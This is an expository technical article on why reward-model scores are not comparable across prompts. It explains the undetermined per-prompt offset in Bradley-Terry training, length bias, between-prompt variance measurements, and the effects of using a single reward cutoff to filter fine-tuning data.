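# Comparing reward model scores across prompts in data filtering and model evaluation

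## What a reward score says, and what its training leaves open

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, it writes a response. It picks each word partly by chance, so it can write many different responses to the same prompt. A reward model is a second program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers rely on these scores because language models produce far more text than people could read and grade. They use the scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model toward higher-scoring responses, and to choose the best of several responses to one prompt.

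Both of these uses compare responses to the same prompt, but developers also compare scores across prompts. They discard training data that scores below a fixed value, choose or order training prompts by the scores of their responses, and report a language model's average score as a measure of its quality. These practices treat a score of 3 on one prompt as about the same as a 3 on another, which standard reward model training does not guarantee.

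### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response a person (or another model) preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an early and influential method for collecting them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The roughly 33,000 prompts covered very different tasks, such as listing five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career and writing a short story about a bear who goes to the beach. Contractors only ranked responses to the same prompt, so they never compared a list of career ideas with a bear story.

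The reward model started as a language model. OpenAI's researchers removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of next word, and had the network output a single number instead. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, describes much the same design as the default today.

To get from preferences to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It gives every contestant a strength and assumes that each wins in proportion to its strength. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and e raised to that score is the response's strength, then the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

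P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, a difference of 0.7 gives about 67 percent, and a difference of 1.3 gives about 79 percent. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means lowering the average of this loss over all pairs:

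loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ).

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the chosen response falls behind.

### The free constant

Take any reward model r and build a second one, r′, by adding to every score an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [ r(x, y₁) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y₂) + c(x) ]
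= r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The probability and the loss depend on the scores only through this difference, so neither changes. If every preference pair compares responses to the same prompt, the data cannot favor r over r′, no matter how many pairs there are or how carefully people label them. The added amount c(x) is the prompt offset. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats two reward functions that differ only by a prompt offset as equivalent, and calls this a well-known under-specification. Training on full rankings of several responses also leaves the offset undetermined.

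The loss allows a different constant to be added to the scores for each prompt. Lambert makes the narrower point that adding one constant to every score changes nothing. That shift alone would be harmless for most purposes, since it preserves the order of all the scores. The InstructGPT team adjusted its reward model so that responses written by its contractors scored 0 on average, which fixes the overall constant but doesn't change the level of the career prompt's scores relative to the bear prompt's.

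The gap comes from the data rather than the Bradley-Terry model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with a chatbot arena, where people vote on answers from competing language models. The arena it discusses had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. Shared opponents link models that were never compared directly, so only one constant, common to all the models' scores, remains free. In ordinary preference data, a response is typically compared only once, with another response to the same prompt. No comparisons link different prompts, so each prompt has its own free constant.

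Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts would provide the missing information about how scores should compare across prompts, and Sun and colleagues argue that nothing in theory rules this out. They also show, under assumptions about how quality is distributed, that two responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than two responses to the same prompt. Annotators who do better on wide differences would therefore label cross-prompt pairs more accurately. This assumes that every response has a true quality on one common scale and that annotators can apply it. It is less clear whether people can sensibly say that a list of career ideas is better than a bear story, which may be part of the reason the usual datasets leave out such comparisons.

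The offset has also done little harm in reinforcement learning, the use for which developers first built reward models. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that reward functions that differ only by a per-prompt offset lead to the same optimal language model under the standard objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes moving too far from the starting model. The language model does not control which prompts it receives, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt does not favor any response over another. In practice, though, such bonuses can make training noisier.

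### Two prompts, four responses

Suppose prompt A is the career question and a reward model gives its two responses 3.1 and 2.4. Prompt B is the bear story, with scores of 0.4 and −0.9. Adding 5 to both B scores makes them 5.4 and 4.1. The differences are still 0.7 on A and 1.3 on B, so the model predicts the same preferences as before and its training loss does not change. But someone who selects the two highest-scoring responses out of the four would take both from A before the change and both from B after it.

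Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, a study of reward models as tools for selecting data, sort common operations by whether a shift of this kind affects them. Applied to the example, these survive:

- the best response to one prompt, which is the first response for both A and B throughout;
- the reward gap, meaning the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt;
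- the difference in average score between two language models that answered the same prompts.

These do not:

- a reward cutoff, one value for all prompts: a cutoff of 2 keeps the two A responses before the shift and all four responses after it;
- pooled selection, which keeps the highest-scoring responses from a collection that spans many prompts;
- an average score read as an absolute figure, which goes from 1.25 to 3.75 although no response has changed.

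Developers normally filter training data with a reward cutoff or pooled selection, which are both in the second list. Prompt selection often uses the prompt mean, the average score of a set of responses to one prompt. Here the means are 2.75 for A and −0.25 for B. The shift raises B's mean to 4.75, so a developer who keeps the prompt with the higher mean would then keep the bear story instead of the career question. Selecting prompts by reward gaps avoids this problem. Mean reward, the average score of one language model's responses over a set of prompts, is in both lists, depending on how the developer uses it. The InstructGPT team used reward scores on a fixed validation set to decide which version of a model to keep. The offsets cancel in that comparison, but they would not if one version had answered mostly career questions and the other mostly requests for stories.

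The gap between the prompt means of 2.75 and −0.25 could also reflect a difference in quality, since the career answers may be good and the bear stories poor. A prompt mean combines the quality of the responses with the prompt offset, and we can't separate the two from the scores alone.

Some descriptions of reward models treat their scores as absolute. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends reward models that score one generated image at a time because they provide "absolute quality assessments" suitable for thresholding and filtering. But the training formula it gives just before this is the Bradley-Terry probability, which contains only differences between the scores of images for the same prompt. Scoring images one at a time does not make those scores absolute. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), by contrast, calls a reward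 model "not an absolute measurement device", which is correct as a statement about what the loss guarantees.

### Ratings, judges and penalties

Some reward models learn from ratings instead. A person grades each response, say from 0 to 4, and training minimizes the squared difference between the score and the grade. Suppose the two bear stories are graded 1 and 0. The scores 0.4 and −0.9 miss by 0.6 and 0.9, for an average squared error of about 0.59. After the shift, the scores 5.4 and 4.1 miss by 4.4 and 4.1, and the average squared error is about 18. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split this loss into two parts. One measures errors in the differences within a prompt, which a shift doesn't change. The other is the squared distance between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating, and it accounts for the entire increase. Training on ratings therefore pushes each prompt's mean score toward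 its mean rating.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) makes the same distinction for labels such as toxicity or factual accuracy. Annotators attach these labels to single responses, so models trained on them have no free constant. How useful the resulting score level is depends on the raters. If they grade stories against what they expect of stories and lists against what they expect of lists, the model will learn to do the same.

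An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade responses on one scale across all prompts, though no training loss enforces that consistency. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5 for qualities such as factuality, clarity and completeness. It then reported the average grade and the share of responses graded 4 or higher, which correspond to averaging rewards and applying a cutoff. It also converted the grades into wins and losses between models on each prompt, on the grounds that relative preferences are less noisy than absolute grades.

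A middle course is to add a term to the Bradley-Terry loss that fixes the level of the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues needed such a term because they combined the scores of several reward models, for instance by taking the median. That median is meaningless if each model has its own offset for the prompt. Their term penalizes the squared sum of the two scores in each preference pair. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty for a reward model that grades mathematical reasoning.

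This removes the free constant, but only by convention. If fully enforced, the penalty would place the A responses at 0.35 and −0.35 and the B responses at 0.65 and −0.65, whether the career answers were excellent or dreadful. The two highest-scoring responses would then be one from each prompt. The convention can make sense for mathematics, where zero is a natural border if every pair contains one correct solution and one faulty one. For stories, zero is only the midpoint between the two scores in a pair.

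*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee et al., 2025) applies a looser version, which pushes the sum of scores over a training batch toward zero. A high offset on one prompt can cancel out a low one on another, so the pressure on any single prompt is weak. The aim was to curb extreme scores, not to make scores comparable across prompts.

### Why undetermined does not mean random

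The proof does not imply that the offsets in a trained reward model are arbitrary. They would be if each prompt had its own reward model. Hong and colleagues describe the theory that way, with a separate Bradley-Terry model for every prompt, but note that in practice a single network with one set of parameters is used for all prompts. Such a network cannot raise the bear prompt's scores by 5 without changing parameters that also produce its scores for other prompts.

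In a toy model, the score is a weight w times the amount of specific detail in the response, plus a weight v times the length of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the v term cancels and the preference data give training no reason to change v from its initial value. The detail term does not cancel, so the comparisons determine w, which then applies to every prompt. A prompt whose responses are all rich in detail will have a high mean score. If detail is a sign of quality everywhere, that high mean is information about quality, even though the training data never compared responses across prompts. The part of the mean that comes from v reflects only the prompt's length and v's initial value. A real network does not separate the two parts this cleanly.

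Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that the average reward a language model will earn on a prompt depends on the offset, so it need not be learnable even in principle. They nevertheless found it predictable from the prompt in the reward models they tested, and they offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference datasets tend to contain many prompts with only a few responses each, which may push a network toward a single scale because that helps it generalize. Some responses, such as refusals to answer, may also lose their comparisons whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a shared low point. But predictable scores can still be inaccurate. If a reward model scores every response to a coding prompt two points too high, its offset is perfectly predictable, and a reward cutoff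 will still let through too much code.

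## What the prompt contributes to a score

A score is the prompt's mean score plus the response's deviation from that mean. The career answers' scores are 2.75 plus or minus 0.35, and the bear stories' are −0.25 plus or minus 0.65. The ranking within each prompt depends only on the deviations. The difference in means accounts for the career answers scoring higher as a group than the bear stories.

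Part of a prompt mean is real quality. Language models give worse answers to hard prompts, and an accurate scorer should give those answers lower scores. Topic and length can also raise or lower the scores of a whole class of prompts with no matching difference in quality. Whatever is left has no pattern and depends on accidents of training, such as the values the network started with. In short,

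prompt mean = quality + effects of topic and length + arbitrary remainder.

A reward model returns only the sum of the prompt's contribution and the response's quality. The 3-point difference between the two means could arise because the career answers were 3 points better, or because they were 2 points worse and the model scored career advice 5 points higher regardless of quality. Scoring more responses would estimate the sum more precisely but wouldn't separate its parts. Separating them requires a measurement from outside the reward model that uses one scale for all prompts, such as absolute human ratings. Comparisons between responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues defend, could also work.

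Automatic checks show that response quality differs between prompts, so the quality part of the prompt's contribution is not zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the 541 prompts of IFEval, a test with instructions that a program can check, and generated six responses to each with two small language models. On half of the prompts, every response had the same outcome, with all six passing on 218 prompts and all six failing on 54. A scorer that gave responses the same mean score on every prompt would miss these differences.

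### How length turns into a difference between prompts

Suppose each extra word adds an amount b to the score, and let g(x, y) stand for everything else that goes into it:

r(x, y) = g(x, y) + b · length(y).

Averaging over the responses to each prompt and subtracting gives

mean(B) − mean(A) = [ average g on B − average g on A ] + b · [ average length on B − average length on A ].

If a reward model adds b points per word, answers to a prompt that calls for longer answers score higher by b times the extra length. If b is 0.005, and lists of careers average 100 words while stories about bears average 600, the stories gain 2.5 points. Between two bear stories of 580 and 620 words, the length bias adds only 0.2 points to the longer one, which raises the predicted preference for it from 50 to about 55 percent. A length bias that hardly affects rankings within a prompt can therefore largely determine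 a comparison between prompts.

Preference pairs include longer and shorter responses to the same prompt, so b, unlike the prompt offset, does not cancel. The data therefore determine b, and the network applies it to every prompt.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) split the reward gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which is the preference the reward model would show if it did not know the prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is what knowing the prompt adds. Both parts are gaps between responses, so the split does not measure score levels, but it helps explain where they come from. Mao and colleagues give length and format as examples of preferences a model can learn regardless of the prompt. These preferences lead to different score levels when prompts call for answers of different lengths or formats.

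The sign of b varies between models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had an incorrect solution and a correct one, both averaging about 170 to 180 words, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477 words. A scorer without length bias would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often in either version. All five models showed a length-related bias. An older model from the OpenAssistant project did no better than chance when the two solutions were of similar length, but usually chose the correct one when it was wordy. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can overcorrect. A bear story's length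 could therefore raise or lower its score, depending on the reward model.

Part of the length effect reflects quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that people usually prefer more detailed responses, which take more words. Some of b is therefore a reward for detail, and a correction that removed all of b would also remove some of the score's information about quality.

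### How much of the variation lies between prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the between-prompt share on two public sets of rated responses. The share is roughly the correlation between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A share of 0 means that responses to the same prompt are no more alike in score than responses to different prompts, and a share of 1 means that all responses to a prompt get the same score.

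The HelpSteer2 sample has 519 prompts with two responses each, and the HelpSteer sample has 378 prompts with four each. People rated every response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. On HelpSteer2, the prompt's share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models and −0.01 for the human ratings, which is within the margin of error of zero. On HelpSteer, it was between 0.45 and 0.65 for eighteen scorers (the same six, other reward models and some LLM judges) and 0.26 for the human ratings. Three of the six reward models were trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. The two groups' ranges overlap, so training on ratings, which fixes the score level, does not by itself produce a low share.

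These figures suggest that reward model scores differ more between prompts than human ratings do, but the human ratings are noisy. A single annotator rated each response in HelpSteer, so random disagreement between annotators makes responses to the same prompt look less alike and lowers the human share. Correcting for this gives a human share between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of a single rater. The upper end of that range lies inside the range for the scorers.

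In HelpSteer2 the human share stays near zero after such a correction. But the ratings were sequential, not independent, and someone who grades two responses to the same prompt in turn may grade them against each other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cannot separate this effect from other differences between the datasets, such as who the raters were and where the responses came from. Some differences between prompts still remained under this procedure, since the same raters' complexity scores have a share of 0.63. But the human share for verbosity is 0.04 in HelpSteer2 and 0.46 in HelpSteer's training data, so the share can depend heavily on the dataset.

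The between-prompt share of variance is a ratio, so it can also be high because differences within prompts are small. To compare scores and ratings in the same units, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a straight line that converts each model's scores into predicted helpfulness ratings. On HelpSteer2, the converted scores had a between-prompt variance of 0.13 to 0.19, compared with about zero for people. On HelpSteer, they had a variance of 0.09 to 0.16, below the 0.22 for people. Because the scores predict ratings only loosely, the conversion shrinks differences both between and within prompts. On HelpSteer, then, differences between prompts make up a larger part of the total variation for models than for people, but they are not larger in rating points.

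A developer could also give a reward model almost any share without changing its preferences. If V(a) is the variance of its prompt means and V(e) the variance of the deviations, adding an offset c(x) changes the share from V(a) / [V(a) + V(e)] to

[V(a) + V(c) + 2 Cov(a, c)] / [V(a) + V(c) + 2 Cov(a, c) + V(e)].

Adding an offset to each prompt's scores can bring the share of variance between prompts to 0 if the offsets cancel the prompt means, or close to 1 if they differ enough from prompt to prompt. A high share therefore does not show whether the differences between prompts are errors or information.

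Attempts to explain the shares by simple features have had little success. Removing the effect of response length lowered the six shares on HelpSteer2 by at most 0.05, and on HelpSteer it left them about the same or raised them. For one model, length accounted for about 31 percent of the variance between prompts and a similar fraction of the variance within them, so removing its effect left the share about the same. Removing the effects of the human ratings for complexity and verbosity changed the shares by at most 0.02. Conversations with several turns explain some of the clustering, since the HelpSteer2 shares were 0.28 to 0.45 on single-turn prompts alone.

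Rewording a prompt, however, changed a response's score by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. If the remainder depended on a prompt's exact wording, the changes would have been larger. Most of the difference between prompts' levels seems to remain after paraphrasing, though it could still be an arbitrary effect of the prompt's topic.

### Replacing the prompt

To find out how much of the clustering comes from the responses' own text, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored every response with the same instruction, such as "Please respond," in place of its original prompt. Any remaining differences between the groups must come from the responses.

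Scores still clustered by prompt under the fixed instruction, which is not very surprising because responses to the same prompt tend to share a topic, vocabulary and length. But the mean score for each prompt changed a great deal, so the response text alone doesn't explain the original score levels. The last column below gives the correlation, across HelpSteer prompts, between the mean score under the original prompt and the mean under the fixed instruction.

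| Reward model | Between-prompt share, original prompts | Between-prompt share, fixed instruction | Correlation of prompt means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

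For five of the six models, the prompts with high mean scores under the fixed instruction are mostly different from those with high means under the original prompts. On HelpSteer, the models' mean scores correlate with mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 under the original prompts, but only at −0.03 to 0.15 under the fixed instruction. The agreement with human ratings therefore depends on scoring each response against the prompt it answers. Some of the new clustering may arise because a detailed bear story in reply to "Please respond." is unlike most reward model training data.

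The correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 also overstate how well a prompt's mean score measures the prompt itself. The model mean and the human mean cover the same four responses, so both are high if those responses happen to be good. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the model mean from half of a prompt's responses and the human mean from the other half, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human means from the two halves correlate at only 0.38, so the reward models capture a fair amount of a weak signal. On HelpSteer2, the correlation drops from 0.36–0.55 to about zero, as expected if the human ratings there contain no detectable differences between prompts.

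The same test on Reddit posts, using comment votes as the reference, gave 0.00 to 0.09 for the models and 0.54 for the votes themselves. Votes depend partly on how many people saw a post, which a reward model has no access to.

Another test holds the response constant and varies the prompt. Each reward model scored the reply "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." under every HelpSteer2 prompt. The correlation between these scores and the mean score of the real responses to each prompt ranged from −0.30 for DPA-Mistral to 0.40 for Tulu 3. Prompts that raise the generic reply's score therefore tend to have higher-scoring real responses under Tulu 3 and lower-scoring ones under DPA-Mistral. Score levels seem to depend on the reward model as well as on the prompt.

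Reward models also give much lower scores to responses that do not fit their prompts. Pairing responses with four randomly chosen wrong prompts lowered their scores by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, and 88 to 99 percent of responses scored highest with their own prompt. Among the mismatched pairs, scores varied about as much with the prompt as with the response. Because all of these pairs are mismatches, differences in quality probably do not explain much of the variation between prompts. An offset specific to each prompt is a more natural explanation.

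The prompt may contribute less to the score in mathematics. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes experiments in which deleting the question generally changed the score less than deleting parts of the written solution. A worked solution often repeats much of the problem, so the reward model can still judge it reasonably well without the question.

### Predicting a prompt's mean score

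Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether a prompt's mean score can be predicted from the prompt, which would be impossible if these means were mostly arbitrary. They used 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five language models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each wrote 32 responses to every prompt. A reward model scored the responses, and the average of each set of 32 scores was the value to predict.

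Hasanaliyev and colleagues predicted each prompt's average score from the prompt alone. An off-the-shelf embedding model turned the prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and a linear model predicted the average score from those numbers. They fitted the linear model on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, separately for each language model. They report R-squared, the fraction of the variance in the average scores that the predictions explain. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the overall average, and 1 is perfect.

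With OpenAssistant's reward model, R-squared was 0.46 to 0.59 across the five language models. Scores from two other reward models were harder to predict, with an R-squared of 0.29 to 0.45 for GRM-2B and 0.22 to 0.44 for InternLM. All three learned from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Part of this success comes from recognizing the category. If coding answers score higher than chat answers on average, a predictor can explain some of the variance just by distinguishing code from chat. This doesn't help within a single category, where R-squared for OpenAssistant's model fell to between 0.19 and 0.50. GRM-2B's coding scores were an exception, with a higher R-squared (0.51 to 0.61) than its scores overall, but its mathematics scores were barely predictable at best, with an R-squared of −0.21 for one language model. For InternLM, most of the R-squared values for mathematics and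 instruction following were close to zero.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues conjecture two possible causes but did not test either. One is that a single scale helps the network generalize, and the other is that refusals give all prompts a low point. They report that a large fraction of refusals does not easily explain the predictions, which is some evidence against refusals as the main cause.

Answer length may also help explain why scores can be predicted from prompts. Fein and colleagues found that the OpenAssistant model, whose average scores were the easiest to predict, favors wordy solutions. It is often clear from a prompt whether it calls for an essay or a number, so a predictor of answer length would also predict part of this model's scores. Hasanaliyev and colleagues did not separate predicting length from predicting scores.

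Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried a similar predictor on their six reward models, and it explained 7 to 31 percent of the variance in HelpSteer2 prompt means. Each mean is taken over two responses instead of 32, so the targets are noisier and the figures are not directly comparable. Prompt length and the number of conversation turns explained 1 to 24 percent.

If the average reward model score for each prompt is predictable, the differences between prompts can't be mostly random. But this doesn't show how much of a prompt's average reflects the quality of the responses.

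Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions for routing, or deciding which of several language models should answer a prompt. Their router predicts the average score each model would earn, subtracts a penalty for the model's size, and picks the model with the highest result. They measured how far the chosen model's expected reward fell short of the best available one at different levels of cost. The router did better than always using one model or choosing at random, and about as well as Zooter, an earlier and more complex router. With two of the three reward models, it also beat a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. With GRM-2B, that rule did slightly better at one cost level.

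This success does not depend on scores being comparable across prompts, because routing compares models on the same prompt. It would work just as well if every prompt had an arbitrary offset, as long as the predictor could learn the differences between models. The method also worked on 12,000 multiple-choice questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where the rewards have no arbitrary offset.

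### Score levels by task, topic and prompt length

The most direct report of score levels differing by task is *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2023), a technical report from Tencent. The preference data covered 61 tasks. Annotators ranked five responses to each prompt, all from the same language model, and the reward model was trained on the comparisons in the usual way. Its scores for code generation were distributed clearly higher than its scores for question answering, and mean scores differed markedly across tasks. Peng and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning would carry the style of code answers over to ordinary questions because code earned higher scores, so they built a reward model that keeps the task averages closer together.

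The report plots the differences without stating the means. The expectation that the code and question-answering distributions would be similar is an assumption, since the language model may have been better at writing code than at answering questions. Rankings within a prompt cannot show whether it was. The report covers reward models for both English and Chinese data but does not give score levels by language.

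Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who do have human ratings to compare scores with, divided the HelpSteer2 prompts into two equal groups by topic. The groups' mean scores differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations for all 17 scorers they tested. This does not necessarily conflict with the Tencent result, because half of a general dataset contains many topics, whose differences can average out.

Prompt length had a clearer effect. Among the 356 single-turn prompts, responses to the longer half scored lower than responses to the shorter half with all 17 scorers. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations and was statistically distinguishable from zero for 15 scorers. Human helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. For ten scorers, the drop was reliably larger than the drop in human ratings. Using one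 of those ten with the same cutoff for all prompts would discard more responses to long prompts than the human ratings justify.

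## Filtering training data with one reward cutoff

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on examples of prompts with good responses. Developers often collect or generate more examples than they want, many of them written by other language models and uneven in quality. To filter them, developers score each prompt-response pair with a reward model or an LLM judge, discard every pair below a chosen reward cutoff and fine-tune on the rest. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this kind of scoring among the typical stages of data curation, alongside the removal of near-duplicates, incoherent text and badly formatted examples. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also describes such scoring as common.

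The cutoff can be a fixed value, such as 0 or 0.7, or a quantile, such as the score that only the top quarter of the examples reach. If every score rises by 5, a fixed cutoff keeps more examples, while a quantile cutoff also rises by 5 and keeps the same ones. But if only the bear stories' scores rise by 5, both kinds of cutoff keep more bear stories, and the quantile cutoff keeps fewer of the other examples.

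### How much of each topic survives

Suppose the scores for one topic are roughly normal, with mean m and standard deviation s. A response survives a cutoff t if its score is at least (t − m)/s standard deviations above the topic's mean. The share kept is therefore

share kept = 1 − Φ( (t − m) / s ),

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below z. The table applies this to two topics with equally many examples, a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1.0 and −0.5.

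| Cutoff | Kept from the topic with mean 1.0 | Kept from the topic with mean −0.5 | First topic's share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 31% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 7% | 88% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.6% | 96% |

These shares are the same whether the first topic has better answers or just a higher prompt offset, because only the mean enters the formula. The imbalance grows with the cutoff, so a developer who raises the cutoff to get better data will also get a narrower mix of topics.

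The same calculation works for single prompts. If the scores have a total variance of 1 and a between-prompt share of p, the prompt means have a standard deviation of √p, and the responses to each prompt have a standard deviation of √(1 − p) around their mean. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured a range of shares for scorers on HelpSteer, and the middle of that range is 0.55. With p = 0.55, a cutoff that keeps 30 percent of all responses keeps about 63 percent of the responses to a prompt whose mean is one standard deviation above the average prompt's, and 3 percent for a prompt one standard deviation below. With the human ratings' share of 0.26, the cutoff would keep 49 and 11 percent.

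A cutoff can also change the length of the answers in the training data. In the earlier example, a length bias of 0.005 points per word gave 600-word stories an advantage of 2.5 points over 100-word lists of careers. Suppose the two kinds of answer are equally good, but the lists score 0 on average and the stories 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff of 2 then keeps 2 percent of the lists and 69 percent of the stories. If the collection is half lists and half stories, filtering raises the average answer length from 350 words to about 580. Filtering with a reward model that has the opposite bias would remove nearly all of the stories.

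Prompt length has a smaller but not negligible measured effect. On single-turn prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that scores dropped by at most 0.39 standard deviations from responses to shorter prompts to responses to longer ones. If scores are normally distributed and the cutoff keeps 30 percent of all responses, the scorer with that drop would keep about 37 percent of responses to the shorter prompts and 23 percent of responses to the longer ones. Human ratings differed by 0.05 standard deviations, which would justify keeping about 31 and 29 percent.

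A single cutoff would change the mix of topics even if the reward model measured quality perfectly. Language models give worse answers to hard prompts, so the cutoff would remove more of those prompts, which may be the ones the developer most wants the model to practice.

### How developers have chosen the value

Researchers have used reward models to filter training data since at least 2023. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites Du and colleagues, whose method, MoDS, uses reward models to judge the quality of instruction data.

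*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes filtering training data with both reward scores and grades from a Llama 3 model. Meta's researchers counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter, or if the Llama model gave it the highest grade on a three-point scale for general English or a two-point scale for code. The two methods often disagreed. The researchers kept every example that either method approved because this gave the best recall on an internal test set, meaning that it missed the fewest good examples. That result was guaranteed, since accepting what either filter accepts can't miss more good examples than using one filter alone. Recall also doesn't measure how many bad examples were kept. The rule does have an advantage for the mix of topics, because examples from a topic with low reward scores can still be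 kept if their Llama grades are high enough.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) set a separate cutoff for each dataset it filtered to train a small LLM judge. It used 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets and scored four of the largest datasets with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on ratings. To choose each cutoff, it trained on that dataset alone and compared the results. It also used these runs to decide whether to include the filtered dataset in the final mixture. The effect of filtering varied between datasets. Separate cutoffs can correct for one dataset scoring higher than another for reasons unrelated to quality, but they can't correct for such differences between prompts in the same dataset.

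Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, used a cutoff of zero to filter training data for a competition on step-by-step logical reasoning, where they took third place. The competition supplied only 24 labeled examples, so they had GPT-4o write reasoning traces for questions from LogiQA, a public set of logic puzzles. They removed malformed traces, which left 1,940, and then kept those that a reward model from the GRM family scored above zero. GRM-2B, the model from that family that Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested, was trained on preference pairs, and zero has no special meaning under that kind of training.

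Yuan and colleagues scored each trace twice, once after a bare instruction and once after an instruction with five similar worked examples. With the bare instruction, 1,309 traces scored above zero, compared with 1,377 with the examples, so the prompt determined whether at least 68 traces passed. When they averaged the two scores, they kept 1,346.

The filter still seems to have helped. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set and measured its reasoning with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of correct items the model finds with the share of its items that are correct. Reasoning F1 was 5.2 with all 1,940 traces and 7.2, 7.7 and 9.0 with the three filtered sets. Each question had only one trace, so the filter relied entirely on comparisons between prompts, and the improvement suggests that the scores contained some information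 about quality across them. However, all of the prompts were logic puzzles, which are much easier to compare with each other than a mixture of stories, code and career advice. The comparison also includes no other cutoff and no random subset of the same size, so it is not evidence for a cutoff of zero in particular.

Not all current filtering uses reward scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open model, describes filtering every domain with rules that remove malformed examples, reasoning with heavy repetition, and text that matches patterns associated with nationalistic narratives. Nvidia's researchers set the amount of data from each dataset by estimating how much data the model needed to reach its best performance on that task alone. A dataset's share of the more than 18 million training samples therefore does not depend on whether a reward model gives it high scores.

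### Cutoffs that mean something

A cutoff is easier to defend if a score has a meaning without comparison to other scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is true of reward models trained on ratings. The paper's rating model was trained on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, where 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful, and its scores usually fall in that range. A cutoff of 3 therefore keeps answers that the model scores as at least mostly helpful. The paper's best model trained on preference pairs gave scores between −33.50 and 2.654 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and no point in that range marks an acceptable answer. The paper concludes that rating-trained models are best suited to filtering fine-tuning data, and cites Nvidia's earlier Nemotron-4 340B as an example. According to the paper, models trained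 on preference pairs can only filter by comparing responses to the same prompt.

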